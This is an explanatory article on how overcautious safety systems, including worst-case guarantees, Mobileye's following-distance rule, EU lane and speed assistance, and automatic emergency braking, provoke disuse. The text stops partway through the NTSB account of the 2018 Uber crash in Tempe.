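# How overcautious safety guarantees lead people to switch safety systems off

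## What a worst-case guarantee is and what its caution costs

A safety system is a device or program that warns people, stops a machine or refuses a request when it detects danger. Examples include collision warnings in cars, alarms on hospital monitors and the filters that make an AI chatbot decline some requests. Any such system can miss a real danger or act when nothing is wrong. Designers usually fear a missed danger more, so they make the system more cautious, which causes more unnecessary warnings and stops. Drivers, nurses and engineers who meet enough of these sometimes switch the system off or stop paying attention to it, which removes its protection.

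A worst-case guarantee, the most cautious kind, is a promise that a safety condition holds for every event in a stated set, however unlikely.

### The constraint and its price

Engineers write the promise as a constraint. Let x stand for the decision, such as a car's speed or the thickness of a beam. Let w stand for whatever the designer does not control, and W for the set of such disturbances that the designer has agreed to guard against. A function g measures danger on a scale where zero or less means safe. The guarantee is then:

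g(x, w) ≤ 0 for every w in W

A worst-case guarantee does not take probability into account. A disturbance that occurs once a century limits the design as tightly as one that occurs every minute, provided both are in W, the set of disturbances the guarantee covers. Disturbances outside W do not limit the design at all. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) contrasts this kind of guarantee with a chance constraint, which has to hold only with a stated probability.

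The choice of W largely determines how much performance is lost to the guarantee. Adding disturbances to W adds conditions that x must meet, so the best achievable performance either falls or stays the same. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of an investor who wants the highest expected return from a portfolio that must not lose money for any market outcome in the set. As a rough rule, a bigger set brings a lower return and a smaller chance of loss.

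One common measure of the performance lost to caution is the "price of robustness", a term that *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) takes from Bertsimas and Sim. It is the performance a design loses in the expected scenario because it also has to cope with all the others. Some of that loss is justified, since the other scenarios do occur. The rest is conservatism, the useful behaviour a system gives up beyond what the actual risk required. Conservatism is harder to measure than the price of robustness because measuring it requires an estimate of the actual risk.

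How much caution people will accept depends on the application. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) finds strict worst-case design sensible for bridges, aircraft and nuclear power plants. For a railway timetable, it may require buffer times so long that the timetable becomes impractical.

A worst-case constraint doesn't have to sacrifice much performance. Bertsimas and colleagues tested the portfolio problem on ten assets and 300 months of market returns, comparing three worst-case versions with an exact probabilistic one. Two of the three came close to the exact version, which at best had a loss probability about 2–3% lower. When the researchers randomly altered the returns by up to 2%, at least one worst-case version always beat the exact one. The third version was noticeably conservative on the original data but held up best when the data changed. On this evidence, overcaution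 comes much more from a badly shaped or oversized W than from the worst-case form itself.

### Proofs, rules and thresholds

People call safety systems "strict" for quite different reasons, and it matters which one they mean.

A proved bound is a theorem showing that the unsafe outcome cannot happen if the stated assumptions hold. For example, the 2023 case study *Slow Down, Move Over* used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion, to prove that a car following another under a certain rule never hits it. The proof also carries over to Python code generated from the model.

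A regulator's absolute requirement is a legal rule without exceptions, such as one requiring a warning to sound every time a car exceeds the posted speed limit. The rule doesn't have to be based on a theorem, and obeying it may or may not make anyone safe.

A miss-averse threshold is an alarm or refusal setting that lets almost no real danger through, though this isn't formally proven. An example is a collision warning set to sound several seconds before any likely impact.

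These can overlap, as when a regulator fixes the numbers that a proof assumes. But most of the field evidence on people disabling or ignoring safety systems concerns miss-averse thresholds, so it applies to proved guarantees only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good where a person feels the intervention directly, because a driver whose car brakes for no visible reason cannot tell whether a theorem or a threshold was responsible. It is weaker where the proved bound is inside an automated planner, because no alarm sounds and the caution instead makes the machine slow or hesitant.

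### A worked guarantee: the safe following distance

The best-known proved bound for ordinary driving comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of provable rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as an alternative to showing safety by test driving. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they thought society would want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by test driving would take around 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after any change to the planning software.

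The simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car ahead. Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The follower takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that moment. It then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two cars do not touch:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

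If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The terms are:

- v, the follower's speed, and u, the leader's speed
- ρ (rho), the follower's response time
- a, the most the follower might accelerate during the response time
- b, the rate at which the follower is sure to brake afterwards
- B, the hardest braking the rule expects of the leader

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance. In one example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 30 + 1 + 128 = 159 m before it stops and the leader covers 56 m, so the safe distance is about 103 m, or 3.4 s at that speed.

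Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the short proof by first fixing the worst behaviour of each car, as above. Because the leader brakes harder than the follower, the follower is the faster car once their speeds have matched, and the gap then shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest. If it is positive at both moments, the cars never collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction, requiring the follower to respond as described whenever the gap falls below d, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

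The theorem doesn't cover events outside its assumptions. Hasuo's example is a comet that hits the leader and stops it dead. More ordinary exceptions are a leader that can brake harder than B, or a follower whose sensors misjudge the gap. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), the formula also needs an extra term when the follower can brake harder than the leader and is moving faster than the leader at the end of the response time.

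In the worked example, under the formula's assumptions, the worst event would end in a collision at any shorter distance. All the conservatism comes from the input values, and the result is sensitive to them. Hasuo quotes a published set of values that differs from the example only in its response time, which is 0.3 s.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 30 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked example) | 103 m | 3.4 s |
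| Response time 0.3 s | 70 m | 2.3 s |
| Own braking 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Leader's braking 6 m/s² | 84 m | 2.8 s |
| Leader stops instantly | 159 m | 5.3 s |

An ordinary stop needs far less room. If the leader brakes at only 4 m/s², and the follower holds its speed for one second before braking equally hard, 30 m is enough. The other 73 m are needed only for harder stops, which are rare.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that raising B makes the assumptions fail less often but also makes the car "extremely defensive". With an unlimited B, it would treat every car ahead as a stationary object and prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values for B. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise describes driving on extreme assumptions as certainly safe but not very useful, and likely to annoy other drivers.

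### What happens on a real motorway

People leave gaps much shorter than 3.4 s. In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018) analysed 75,353 stretches of highway car-following by camera-equipped cars in Michigan. The average driver kept a gap of 1.42 s (about 43 m at 30 m/s), and the middle half kept between 1.21 and 1.60 s. The sample leans towards short gaps because the researchers kept only cases with the car ahead within 90 m, which excludes any driver who left 103 m.

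Drone recordings avoid that limit and still show short gaps. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), by the German insurers' accident research body UDV, found that on German motorways with two lanes in each direction, more than 60% of gaps in the left lane were under 2 s and 28% were under 1 s, while 23% in the right lane were under 2 s. Germany's recommended minimum is equivalent to 1.8 s. *Modeling Headway Distribution by Lane and Vehicle Type for Expressways* (2026), which used other German drone data, reports median gaps between cars of 1.64 s in the left lane and 2.24 s in the right, after excluding gaps under 1 s and over 8 s. British drivers seem to leave more room when traffic flows freely. The AA's *Drivers still ignore two second gap* reports that most leave two to four seconds and a quarter leave less than two.

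This doesn't make the human gap the right one. According to UDV, insufficient distance accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022. So the difference between 1.4 s and 3.4 s is partly protection that human drivers go without and partly conservatism. Still, hard braking is rare. For each driver, Huang and colleagues found the deceleration that the driver exceeded only 2.5% of the time when braking in highway car-following. It averaged 2.8 m/s² across drivers, about a third of the 8 m/s² in the worked example.

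Other cars also move into a long gap. In the Michigan data, highway cut-ins began on average 75.8 m ahead of the car behind, and about 90% began less than 96 m ahead. The camera's limited range lowers these figures, and cut-ins might start further ahead of a car that left more room. But a typical cut-in would still put the new leader inside the 103 m gap.

If both cars are doing 30 m/s, a cut-in at 76 m leaves the follower 27 m short of the safe distance. RSS does not then require the follower to brake hard, because the basic rule puts the duty on the car moving sideways, which must stop its sideways movement. The follower should still plan a way back to a safe distance. It can slow to about 27 m/s, where the safe distance is 77 m, nearly the gap it already has. Or it can drop back by driving 2 m/s slower than the leader for about 13 seconds, but that opens the same space to another car.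 In dense traffic the follower could repeat this many times and fall steadily further behind.

Tests of real automated vehicles have found different levels of caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) graded responses to staged situations, including cut-ins, on a five-step scale from "Aggressive" to "Ultra-Conservative". In one set of runs, 98 of 108 received the most cautious grade, compared with 20 of 108 in another set.

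### False alarms and base rates

Suppose a carmaker used the 103 m rule to trigger a warning to a human driver. At motorway speed, the warning would sound nearly all the time for most of the drivers in the Michigan study. Each warning would be correct by the rule, but few drivers would see a reason to act on it.

A nuisance alarm is a warning that is technically correct but calls for no action. A false alarm is a warning or intervention that occurs when the dangerous condition is absent, such as a collision warning set off by a radar reflection on an empty road. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, make nearly the same distinction for collision warnings. They use "false alarms" for warnings that correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, and "unnecessary alarms" for warnings in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous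 but the driver does not. Better sensors can remove many false alarms, but nuisance alarms will persist until someone changes the rule that triggers them.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. The base rate is how often the dangerous condition occurs among all the situations the system judges. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. With a base rate p, a detection rate h and a false-alarm rate f (the share of harmless situations that set off an alarm), it is:

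positive predictive value = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

If danger is present in 1 out of 10,000 situations, a million situations include 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A system that detects 99.9% of dangers catches practically all 100. If it also reacts to 1% of the harmless situations, it produces 9,999 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If the false-alarm rate is cut to 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 11 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01%.

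Raising the detection rate from 99.9% to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only a tenth of a real alarm per million situations. But a threshold set to avoid misses can add many false alarms. Suppose a designer makes the system more sensitive, so that the detection rate rises from 99% to 99.9% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. Per million situations, the system then catches about one more danger and raises about 9,000 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a miss means a death and an alarm only requires a glance at the mirror, as long as people keep responding to the alarms.

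Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They pointed out that systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates already existed, but that the probability of a collision given an alarm could still be quite low because collisions are rare. They also noted that experience with other technologies confirmed that drivers dislike false warnings.

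### Disuse

The same year, Parasuraman and Riley used the word "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation. They named false alarms as a common cause, and traced many false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses. For safety systems, disuse means switching off, ignoring, bypassing or replacing a system that works as designed. For example, a driver turns off a lane warning, a nurse stops looking up when a monitor sounds, an engineer wires around an interlock, or a user leaves a chatbot that refuses too much for one that refuses less. Turning off a broken alarm is not disuse. Neither is putting more realistic numbers into a formula, though that does change what the system guarantees.

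Disuse can also happen without any alarm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. They contrast this with misuse, in which people rely on automation too much. Their example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

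Disuse can cancel the benefit of extra caution. If a strict system would prevent 90 out of 100 accidents with every driver using it, but only half of drivers leave it on, it prevents 45. A looser system that would prevent 70, and that 90% of drivers leave on, prevents 63. The strict system prevents more accidents only if more than 70% of drivers leave it on. Real cases are more complicated, because the drivers who switch a system off may not be average drivers, and because someone who has stopped trusting an alarm may still react to it late, or half the time.

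## Lane-keeping and speed-limit warnings in cars

Lane warnings provide some of the most direct data on disuse, because researchers can check a parked car to see whether the system is switched on. Speed-limit warnings are newer, and there is less evidence on them. The European Union requires both in new cars, so millions of drivers now decide on each trip whether to leave them on.

### How the systems decide to act

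A lane departure warning uses a camera to find the painted lines and works out how far the tyres are from them. Lane-keeping assistance also gently steers or brakes the car back into its lane. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) requires the warning to come before a tyre is more than 0.3 m over the line, at sideways speeds of 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, and to work at least when the car is travelling between 65 and 130 km/h. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the tyre covers that 0.3 m in 0.6 s. To give drivers more time, a manufacturer has to warn them while the car is still in its lane, and the system will then also warn drivers who were about to straighten up anyway.

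The camera measures only the car's position, so a driver who moves gently into the next lane without indicating produces the same picture as one who is falling asleep. The regulation lets manufacturers suppress the warning when the driver's actions show an intention to leave the lane, and they have to document how their system recognises this. *Lane Departure Warning Mechanism of Limited False Alarm Rate* attributes the many false alarms of current systems to the fact that they rely only on the distance to the road edge.

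Roadworks can cause false lane warnings because temporary lines often run beside or across the old ones. A driver who correctly follows the diversion may cross an old line that the camera still detects. Worn paint can also cause false warnings. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* cites a US survey of 301 drivers whose cars gave lane warnings but did not steer. Of these drivers, 47% had received erroneous warnings, usually where the markings were poor or covered.

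When the European Commission wrote the lane-keeping rules, it reasoned that unnecessary corrections "may prompt the driver to switch the system off". Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, and current technology has difficulty telling whether they mean to. The rules therefore require the car to warn at both dashed and solid lines but to steer back only at solid ones. The Commission accepted less protection at dashed lines in the hope that more drivers would leave the system on.

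Intelligent speed assistance compares the speedometer with a speed limit taken from a camera, a digital map or both. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a manufacturer can choose a flashing light followed by a sound, a flashing light followed by a vibrating or stiffened accelerator, or a stiffened accelerator alone. It can also fit a speed control that cuts engine power, which the driver overrides by pressing the accelerator harder. The delay before the sound depends on how far the car is over the limit. On a 50 km/h road, the sound starts after six seconds when the car is just over the limit and after three seconds at 65 km/h. The Commission capped the sound at five seconds to reduce annoyance.

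A driver doing 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is breaking the law but may still find the warning sound a nuisance. Misread signs cause false alarms. Which?, a British consumer organisation, lists signs on parallel roads, unofficial signs and digital signs as sources of error. At roadworks, the car's map may still show the normal limit while a temporary sign shows a lower one. The EU approval procedure therefore checks that the car can read signs that are missing from its map. But the procedure requires those signs to be clean, undamaged and uncovered, and real roadworks signs often aren't.

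### What researchers saw at car dealerships

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has sent researchers to dealership service departments to record which systems were on in the waiting cars. In an early study that covered only Hondas, a third of the cars had lane departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017).

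In 2016, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues repeated the study with 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers and found 51% of the lane systems on (*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, 2018). IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that the share had risen to 87% in the latest study, which covered nearly 2,400 vehicles around Washington, D.C. Front crash prevention was on in 96% of the vehicles.

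The 2016 and 2024 studies both covered systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so the setting reflects either the driver's choice or an unchanged factory setting. The method is limited because owners who return to a branded dealership may differ from other owners, and because drivers may ignore a system that is on.

Use varied a lot with the design:

| Comparison | Share switched on |
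|---|---|
| Lane warnings, 2016: vibration / sound | 54% / 46% |
| Lane systems, 2016: Volvo XC90, with its off switch in a menu / all vehicles | 86% / 51% |
| Speed warnings, 2024: visual / audible | 71% / 14% |

Ian Reagan, who led the 2016 study, said that lane alerts can sound fairly often in regular driving when there is no imminent danger, and that beeps seem to annoy people more than vibrations do. Most of the lane systems in his sample had an off button, but Volvo drivers had to go through several menu steps to switch theirs off.

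By 2024 the switch had moved into a menu in a little over half of the cars, and four of the six manufacturers used vibration or offered it as an option. Use was substantially lower for the two manufacturers that had kept visual and audible alerts. IIHS credits both changes, along with growing acceptance of the technology, but does not separate their effects.

In 2016, use was eight percentage points higher with vibration than with sound, so a complete change from sound to vibration would explain at most eight of the 36 points by which use rose. Use in the Volvo was 35 points above the average. If the 2024 cars with menus had matched the Volvo and the rest had stayed at the old average, about 70% of systems would have been on, so making the system harder to switch off would account for about half of the rise. This rough estimate is weak because it rests on a single model, and because Volvo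 buyers may care more about safety than most.

The type of system also changed. In 2016, systems that only warned were the most common and the least used. By 2024 they made up 1% of the sample, and 76% of the cars had their steering correction on. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, the 2024 study, lists the shift away from warning-only systems in its abstract as one possible reason for the rise.

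Automatic steering correction can help even drivers who left it on only because turning it off in the menu was too much trouble. A warning helps only if the driver responds, so hiding its off switch probably adds less protection than would be expected from the usage figures.

The gap in use between visual and audible speed alerts is much wider than any gap between lane alerts, but not all of it comes from drivers turning the sound off. IIHS recommends that manufacturers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled, so some owners without an audible alert may never have turned it on. Visual alerts may also be popular partly because they are easy to miss. Drivers who used the sound tended to choose a higher threshold than those who used only the visual alert. IIHS suggests a default of 5 or 10 mph over the limit, or a percentage, which would keep the alert useful on slow residential streets. The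 EU rule allows a tolerance of only about 3%.

### What drivers say they do

Surveys give higher but widely varying figures for disuse. In January 2025 Which? asked 1,561 British car owners about five assistance systems, and 54% said they sometimes or always turned off at least one. Speed assistance had the highest figure at 46%, followed by lane keeping at 42% and emergency braking at 34%. Most of those who disabled speed assistance felt they didn't need it. Half of those who turned off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One owner said her Hyundai had read the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80 mph, and that it corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars.

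The Australian insurer AAMI got a much lower figure from a survey of more than 480,000 people who had made claims. Almost one in five had turned off some of their assistance systems, according to Smy, in *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*. Of these, 45% said they turned off the lane system first, which is about 9% of everyone asked. The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference from Britain. Which? asked about switching a system off some of the time, and reported the share among people who use it. AAMI's sample may include drivers whose cars don't have the systems.

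German truck drivers single out lane keeping even more clearly. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC)'s *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 500 drivers surveyed by the German Road Safety Council turned it off, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. ETSC attributes much of this to poor training. About 32% of the drivers had received no briefing on the systems, and 45% had relied on informal advice from colleagues. But 53% also found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and a briefing would not make those less frequent.

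Heavy vehicles already have speed limiters, and the EU regulation suspends many speed warnings when a truck is travelling close to its limiter setting. This may explain the low figure for speed assistance.

Drivers accept some kinds of assistance more readily than others. In a survey of more than 13,500 members of European motoring clubs, nearly a third did not use lane keeping and another third turned it off, according to FIA, the international federation of such clubs. By contrast, FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) found that only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, and that 69% used it frequently or all the time. Cruise control does a job the driver has asked for, whereas lane keeping acts unasked and makes many unwelcome corrections.

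The surveys and the dealership counts can both be right because they measure different things. If 42% of drivers switch lane keeping off on a third of their trips, it is on for 86% of all trips, which is close to the American figure. The protection delivered depends more on the share of trips with the system on than on the share of drivers who have ever switched it off. In all the sources, drivers turn off lane keeping more readily than emergency braking.

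### Accuracy per kilometre and accuracy per sign

In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for insurers, published a study of how well speed assistance reads the limit. Its team drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles over more than three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They measured the share of the distance over which each car displayed the right limit and the share of limit changes it got right. They ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

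| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The two measures differ because a wrong reading often lasts only a short distance. If a car gets five of the 50 changes of limit wrong on a 100 km drive, and each error lasts 300 m, the display is wrong for 1.5 km. The car scores 98.5% by distance and 90% by change, almost the same as the BMW, but the driver encounters an error every 20 km on average. Long stretches of motorway with a constant limit raise the distance score, although they hardly test the system.

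If every error began at a change in the speed limit, Thatcham's figures imply that the BMW's average error covered about a sixth of the average distance between changes, and the MG's about a third. So the MG made more errors and took longer to correct them.

EU approval depends mainly on distance. The car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of a test drive, normally 400 km long, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, rural roads and motorways. The European Commission also requires a test of individual signs, which the car must recognise within two seconds of passing them, but the test needs only three signs that show a number and three that don't, all in good condition. On Thatcham's roads, the MG would have only just met the 90% requirement while getting one speed-limit change in four wrong.

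Neither score distinguishes limits read too low, which set off false alarms, from limits read too high, which keep the system silent while the driver speeds. The size of the error also matters. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. All three cars sometimes showed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Where adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, such a reading can make the car brake or accelerate harshly. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter out impossible values. This looks like an easy way to remove false alarms without missing any real limit.

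Al-Ani called these errors "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off", but Thatcham measured accuracy, not switching off. In the Which? survey, the most common reason for switching the system off was that drivers felt they didn't need it. Better sign reading would help drivers who have lost trust in the system but would do little for those who want to exceed the limit.

Insurers have mixed incentives here too. Smy quotes Al-Ani telling Which? that a car which intervenes sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive". Such a car is more insurable only if the owner leaves the system on.

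### A warning that returns with every journey

Both EU regulations require the system to turn back on each time the driver starts the car. To turn lane keeping off completely, the driver must take at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button. Muting its sound must be easy and leave the steering correction working. The driver can turn off speed assistance entirely or turn off only its warning, and the manufacturer may add a button that mutes a single alert. Britain has not adopted these rules, but Which? notes that most British cars run software designed for both markets.

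Because the system comes back on with each restart, drivers who don't want it must switch it off on every trip, and those who forget or can't be bothered keep the protection. Defaults seem to matter. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* also describes 184 owners of a lane-keeping system that started every trip switched off. Only 15% always had it on, 22% never used it and another 22% didn't know they had it. Of the 301 owners whose systems only gave warnings, 69% always used them. The systems differed in other ways, so the default can't explain the whole gap.

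A restart, however, does not fix the cause of the annoyance. An owner whose car misreads the same sign every morning has to silence the warning each time, and may come to resent the other warnings too. Restarting is easier to defend for a system that is usually right.

The rule also makes dealership counts useless in Europe, because the system is on in any car that someone has just started. The European Commission therefore required manufacturers to report the share of time or distance driven with speed assistance on and off, separately for sound, vibration, accelerator resistance and speed control. National authorities had to pass on the totals from July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. These data could show how much driving each type of warning covers, which surveys and counts of parked cars cannot.

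The United States has no such mandate, but IIHS is preparing a rating for speed assistance. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) checks whether the system comes back on after a restart and records how the car responds at 5–9, 10–14, and 15 mph or more over the limit. After a first round of testing, IIHS will decide how to score the results.

### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

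Euro NCAP, which awards new cars up to five stars for safety, has begun to score how acceptable these systems are to drivers. Euro NCAP (2025) announced the change in response to complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. Smooth and intuitive lane support now earns points. For the highest ratings, a car must also track the driver's eyes and head and adjust the sensitivity of its assistance systems to the driver's state. A driver who crosses a line while watching the road probably means to, unlike one who is looking at a phone, so the car can hold back some warnings without missing many unintended drifts.

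Euro NCAP now has a separate road test for speed-limit accuracy. Until 2025 the route was only 100 km long, according to its *On-road driving*. The *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) sets a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries and scores accuracy both by distance and by event. An event is a change in either the real limit or the displayed one, so a false limit on the display counts against the car even where the real limit stays the same. Adding events is an improvement on scoring by distance alone, especially as at least 60% of the route in each country is highway.

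The incentive is modest, however, because each accuracy measure is worth two of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. A car has to exceed 80% accuracy by distance. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), an earlier draft, set the same threshold for events, but the July 2026 version has "> 80 -10%", which apparently lowers the event threshold to 70%. The MG's 74.3% in Thatcham's test would fail the draft threshold and pass the newer one, although the two organisations used different routes. Al-Ani has suggested a minimum of 90%.

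### What crash data show

*Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Kuehn and Bende, 2026) reports that unintentional lane departures make up about 7% of the accidents caused by cars in the German insurers' accident database, but about 43% of the deaths. The database covers only accidents with injuries and at least €15,000 in costs. For the United States, IIHS cites an estimate that lane departure warning is relevant to 23% of fatal crashes.

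The measured benefit is far smaller than that potential. Cars with lane departure prevention have 11% fewer single-vehicle and head-on crashes and 21% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS figures reported by Auto Service World. By comparison, automatic emergency braking reduces the crashes it addresses by 50%, according to slides published by NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators. The lane figures include all cars that have the system, whether or not it was on, so they probably understate its effect when it is on.

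The newest German evidence is too limited to settle whether lane support makes lane-departure accidents less deadly. Kuehn and Bende compared 59 such accidents in cars without lane support with 16 in cars that had it. About 12% of the accidents without the system were fatal (seven), compared with 6% of those with it (one). One more fatal accident in the smaller group would have erased the difference. The researchers ran no significance test because they had so few cases. They also could not always tell whether the driver had switched the system off, so disuse may hide part of its effect.

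Kuehn and Bende recommend that lane systems stay permanently active while the car is moving. This would prevent drivers from switching them off, but drivers would still have the same reasons for wanting to, and they could still ignore the warnings or steer against the corrections.

The best evidence on speed assistance is about speeding rather than crashes. IIHS cites a Swedish trial in which several thousand drivers used different versions for more than a year, and speeding violations fell with every version. In a US trial, frequent speeders drove 8 mph or more over the limit much less often while the warnings were active. The potential benefit is large, since speed-related crashes killed 11,288 people in the United States in 2024, 29% of all road deaths. But the US participants had volunteered to drive with the warnings, and drivers who silence them at the start of every trip may be the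 ones who need them most.

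## Automatic emergency braking and the brakes Uber suppressed

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't braked hard enough. American drivers leave it on more often than lane or speed warnings, although braking by mistake is far more dangerous than a needless beep. The best-documented case of people cutting back this kind of protection involved developers at Uber, who had programmed the company's self-driving test cars to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid braking for hazards that didn't exist. In March 2018, one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

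### When a car should brake by itself

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead, brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

The designer has to decide how late the automatic braking can start. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and can slow down at a rate b, needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. It must therefore start braking when the obstacle is v/2b seconds away at its current speed. The driver could also steer around the obstacle, and the time needed for that hardly depends on speed. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s. If the car brakes at 9 m/s², which is near the limit on a dry road, the latest moments are:

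| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest braking | Latest swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 7 m | 0.6 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 60 km/h | 15 m | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |

At 40 km/h, the system can wait to brake until it is too late to swerve, so it rarely interrupts a driver who was about to steer clear. At 80 km/h, it has to brake about 0.3 s before that point to always avoid contact, so it will sometimes brake for drivers who planned to swerve or change lanes. It also has to predict further ahead, which makes errors more likely.

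A false activation is dangerous mainly because the car behind may not stop in time. The average Michigan driver in the car-following study kept a gap of 1.42 s. If the car in front makes an emergency stop for no reason and the follower brakes equally hard, they collide unless the follower responds within 1.42 s. A short burst of braking leaves more room, but many drivers follow more closely than 1.42 s.

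The base-rate problem applies to braking too. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. The United States has very roughly 260 million such vehicles, so the average one is the striking car in such a crash less than once in a hundred years. If it braked automatically for no reason once every ten years, false activations would outnumber those crashes by more than ten to one.

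In February 2022 the US regulator opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after drivers filed 354 complaints of unwanted braking in nine months, and another of about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 similar complaints. That is roughly one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. Most drivers who experience a false activation probably never complain to a regulator, so the true rates must be higher. The Tesla complaints involved cars using features such as adaptive cruise control, so emergency braking may not have been responsible.

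### The last six seconds in Tempe

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself along a test route at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

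| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
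| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

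The sensors detected the woman early, but the software never identified her as crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions. It also didn't assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian anyway.

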